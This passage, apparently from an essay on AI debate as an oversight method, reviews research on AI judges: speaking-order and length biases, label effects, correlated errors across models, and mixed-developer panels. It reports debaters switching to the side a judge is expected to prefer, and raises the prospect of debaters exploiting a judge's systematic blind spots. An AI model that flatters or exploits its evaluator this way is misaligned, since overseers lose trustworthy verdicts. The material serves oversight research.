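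| A credible source strengthens a frame | Hide the debaters' names | Labels change verdicts on written work |

### Evenly matched debaters

Opposing frames cancel only if they are about equally strong, and a debater's skill makes its frame stronger. In the earlier log-odds illustration, a more skilful debater who added 0.8 to the weaker, false frame would lower the judge's belief in the truth from 60% to 40%.

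In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate 145 moral dilemmas and other contentious questions. Each model argued both sides against every other model, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged. OpenAI's o3 won more than 70% of its debates. But the judge gave the same answer to a given question about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing, so debating skill probably mattered most on the closer questions.

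The simplest way to match the debaters' skill is to use two copies of one model, as Kenton and colleagues did in training. But the copies may still not be equally persuasive. In the 2025 study, all four models were more persuasive when they defended the position they had favoured beforehand. This helps the judge if that position is right and harms the judge if it is wrong. The experiment can't show which happens more often, because its questions had no agreed answers.

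### When the judge decides and who speaks first

In Chong and Druckman's experiments, people who formed an opinion while reading one side often kept it after reading the other. A judge who scores one debater's case before hearing the opponent could do the same.

*Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) offers indirect evidence. Three AI agents, one Republican, one Democratic and one neutral, debated American political issues in all six possible speaking orders. In the early rounds, all the agents leaned further right if the Republican had spoken first and further left if the Democrat had. By the closing remarks, this difference had mostly disappeared. A verdict given early would therefore have depended more on speaking order than one given at the end. But these agents were debaters, and a separate judge might behave differently.

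Experiments with human judges often break this rule on purpose. Rahman and colleagues asked people for an answer before the debate to measure the change, as did Carro and colleagues in their 2026 study. Someone who has already given an answer may be reluctant to abandon it, so both studies could understate how much debate helps. In the 2026 study, people who started less confident improved by about 4 percentage points more than confident people, but the difference could be due to chance.

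More direct tests of speaking order differ on which speaker benefits. Liu and colleagues report that human judges in the detective-story experiment chose the side with the rhetorical tricks 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. The AI judge in the 2025 study favoured the second speaker in five of the six model pairings. Those debaters took turns, so the second speaker could answer the first speaker's latest statement and had the last word. In *When Order Matters* (2026), where AI agents discussed a question and reached a majority answer, the first speaker had the most influence. The groups were less accurate when their strongest member spoke last than when it spoke first.

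A developer therefore can't fix the problem by always giving the same side the first or last word. One solution is to have both debaters write each statement at the same time, without seeing what the other is writing, and show the judge every round in both orders. If the debaters take turns, their replies refer to what came before, so the developer has to rerun the whole debate with the other side opening.

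Suppose the true side deserves a probability of 60%, but speaking second adds 0.8 to a debater's log-odds and speaking first subtracts 0.8. The judge then gives the true side 77% when it speaks second and 40% when it speaks first. Running the debate in both orders and averaging the verdicts gives just under 60%. Choosing the order at random gives the same average over many questions, with one debate per question instead of two, but each verdict is still off by 17 or 20 points. Errors of that size may be tolerable in training, where neither side gains from its position in the long run, but they make a random order a poor way to settle one important decision, such as whether to release a system.

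Running both orders also shows which verdicts depend on the order. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), reversing the order of two answers changed 32% of a very small model's verdicts and 12% to 15% of stronger models' verdicts.

### Length and names

In the urban growth experiment, two weak frames did not beat one strong frame, but a second strong frame added about half as much as the first. So extra space should help a debater more if they have a good point to repeat than if they have only poor ones.

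AI judges may also respond to length itself. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports that the smallest judge's bias towards padded answers was about four times as large as that of the stronger judges. Among the human judges of the detective stories, wordier speeches shifted verdicts by 11.1 percentage points, more than any of the other three tricks. That estimate has a margin of error of about 11 points, and the longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so length may not have been the cause.

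The best evidence for a word limit comes from Kenton and colleagues, whose critic won almost every debate until they restricted it to 150 words. But they limited only critiques and rebuttals, not the original solution, so they did not test equal limits. They also warn that a short critique may leave out detail that would have helped the judge. Explaining why a claim is false can take more words than making it, so equal limits might favour a debater who makes many false claims quickly. A word limit also doesn't stop a debater from using all its words on one point.

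The case for hiding names is stronger, at least for AI judges. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) had five open models compare two summaries written by the same language model. Labelling one summary as a language model's and the other as an older kind of system's shifted 29% to 51% of the verdicts towards the favoured label. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), judges preferred answers labelled as an expert's, followed by those labelled as human, AI-written and of unknown origin, in that order. Their written explanations rarely mentioned the label, so reading them would not have revealed the bias.

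Names also affect how agents respond to one another. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) found that agents were far more likely to adopt another agent's answer uncritically than to stubbornly keep their own. Hiding who wrote each answer reduced both tendencies.

Removing a name may not make a debater anonymous. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), a simple program correctly identified which of ten models had made a set of choices in 51% of cases, compared with 10% for guessing. Hiding names can also deprive the judge of useful evidence, because a debater with a long record of accurate statements deserves some extra trust. The judge loses the least evidence when both debaters are copies of the same model, since their names then give no indication of which one is right.

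### When both debaters miss the same point

All five rules assume that at least one debater raises each consideration that matters. Suppose a judge has to decide whether to accept an AI agent's software, which scores +6 for speed, −4 for running costs and −10 for security. One debater stresses speed and the other stresses cost. If the frames cancel, the judge gives speed and cost equal weight, gets an average of +1 and accepts the software. The average of all three scores is about −2.7. The judge could follow every rule and still accept insecure software because neither debater raised security.

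The debater arguing against the software has a reason to mention its security flaw, so competition should expose the flaw unless that debater hasn't noticed it or has learned that this judge doesn't care about security.

AI debaters adapt to what they expect a judge to want. In parts of their 2025 study, Carro and colleagues described the judge as disagreeing with the model's own view, then let the model choose a side. The models often switched to the side they expected the judge to prefer. Assigning opposite sides stops debaters from defending the same answer, but both could still limit their appeals to what the judge already values.

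The evidence on shared blind spots comes mainly from tests in which different models answer the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied 71 models on questions with one right and three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. Random picks among the wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

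Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others to everyone. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any claim that models agree "too much" depends on the baseline and on which models and questions the researchers compare. But whatever the cause, shared mistakes do the same harm to a judge who relies on one model to catch another's errors.

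Accurate models also agree often simply because both are right, so researchers need to subtract that agreement. One measure is

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. If each is right 90% of the time, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If they actually match on 91% of questions, $k$ is 0.5. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to take account of which wrong answer each model gave and how confident it was. They found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

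*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also finds a lot of overlap. Models that failed one of its legal questions chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. A debate would at least let a lone correct model, which a vote ignores, explain its answer.

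These studies measure shared wrong answers, so we can only infer that models which share them also overlook the same considerations when they argue. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives some reason to expect this. It found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and suggests shared framings in their training data as one possible cause.

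Assigning sides may limit the damage. A debater that has to defend the right answer will look for reasons to support it, even if it would have chosen the wrong one. A critic that is free to agree, as in the debates Elasky and colleagues ran, doesn't provide this protection when it shares the solver's mistake.

### Would debaters from different developers help?

Using models from different developers seems to make their errors only slightly more independent. After allowing for accuracy and other characteristics, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer about 2 percentage points more often in the set of 71 models, and 7 points more often in the larger set. Accuracy mattered more in the smaller set, where agreement rose by about 5 points for each standard deviation increase in one model's accuracy. Two highly accurate models from different companies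 could therefore share more mistakes than two less accurate models from the same company. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also warns that counting developers or model families can overstate how independent a group of models is.

Experiments with mixed groups have had uneven results. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), most mixed groups performed between the best and worst single-model groups. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), mixed teams did worse than the better of the two corresponding single-model teams in six of eight comparisons, but one mixed team solved 62.0% of a set of hard maths problems when the single-model teams solved 39.3% and 20.7%. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) gives a more favourable account of earlier research, describing a mixture of models as the most consistently positive influence on debate.

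The benefit may be clearer when one participant is dishonest. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) found that including an honest model from another family improved groups with a malicious member in every setting. But in most of this research the agents worked together towards an answer, so it is only indirect evidence about rivals arguing before a judge.

Using debating models from different developers also makes it harder to match the models' skill. A developer can deal with this by having each model argue each side. If the developer also swaps the speaking order, every question needs four verdicts instead of one.

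Giving debaters different evidence may help more than using models from different developers. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) found that agents with the same model and the same evidence mostly adjusted judgments they had already made. In the software example, giving one debater tools for attacking the program might reveal the security flaw even if both debaters were copies of the same model. This is a guess about adversarial debate, based on the better results researchers get when debaters know something the judge does not.

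The judge can share the blind spot too. Goel and colleagues asked AI judges to mark answers without an answer key and found that the judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test.

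Adding more copies of the same judge does little to help. If the errors of $N$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, they are worth roughly

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same model, which makes ten copies worth about 1.4 independent forecasters.

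Discussion can make a panel of identical judges worse. When Carro and colleagues had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a debate, a copy that was right but outnumbered gave up its answer 25.8% of the time, while an outnumbered copy that was wrong corrected itself only 17.7% of the time. Panels of seven judges drawn from different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% accuracy during discussion, but these judges were also given different personas, which may have helped. Groups of people improved without any discussion, with their majority vote right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards.

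A judge can also keep in mind that both cases in a debate may be flawed. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people could ask an AI assistant for an argument for each answer, and the instructions warned that both arguments might be flawed. If both can be flawed, a mistake in one doesn't prove the other right. The warning gives the judge a reason to look for considerations that both debaters missed, though it can't supply them.

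### How far does the comparison with voters hold?

Voters mostly weigh values, but evaluators often have to establish a fact, so a frame that draws their attention away from a failed test can lead them to the wrong answer. This difference is smaller when evaluators compare research proposals or answer moral questions, because much of that work is deciding what matters.

A more serious objection is that an AI judge may rule on thousands of answers from a system that learns from its verdicts. Chong and Druckman's participants read only a few short texts, and nobody designed the political frames to exploit a particular participant. Kenton and colleagues tested the AI judge's situation directly, and the judge's performance took much longer to decline with a critic than without one.

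Voudouris argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debaters could steer an argument towards whatever the judge systematically gets wrong. If so, a pretest of each frame's strength would soon be out of date, because the debaters would keep finding stronger frames. Voudouris suggests that juries of people could partly solve this problem, but only if the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated.

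Memory is another difference between people and AI judges. When people read rival frames weeks apart, the effect of the first had often faded by the time they read the second. An AI judge can have the whole transcript in front of it, and it may start each debate with no memory of the last. The findings about fading therefore probably don't apply to it, though this is an inference from how such systems work. Order still affects AI judges, so there must be other causes, such as a final argument that goes unanswered. Human evaluators who follow a project for weeks will forget things much as voters do.

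The main argument for the comparison is that conflict may make any judge look more closely at whether a consideration is relevant. Chong and Druckman inferred this largely from which frames won, because they could not observe people's reasoning. Elasky and colleagues could read what their AI judges wrote and found no general increase in checking. Adding a critic made little difference to checking in three pairings and reduced it in the other two.

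The idea may still be right about people. In the detective-story study, judges who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This shows at most that attending to evidence goes with better judgment, because Liu and colleagues did not test whether the conflict between the debaters led judges to attend to it. A developer could instead make checking part of the rules. If one debater claims that a certain input crashes the program, the judge would have to run that input before giving a verdict.
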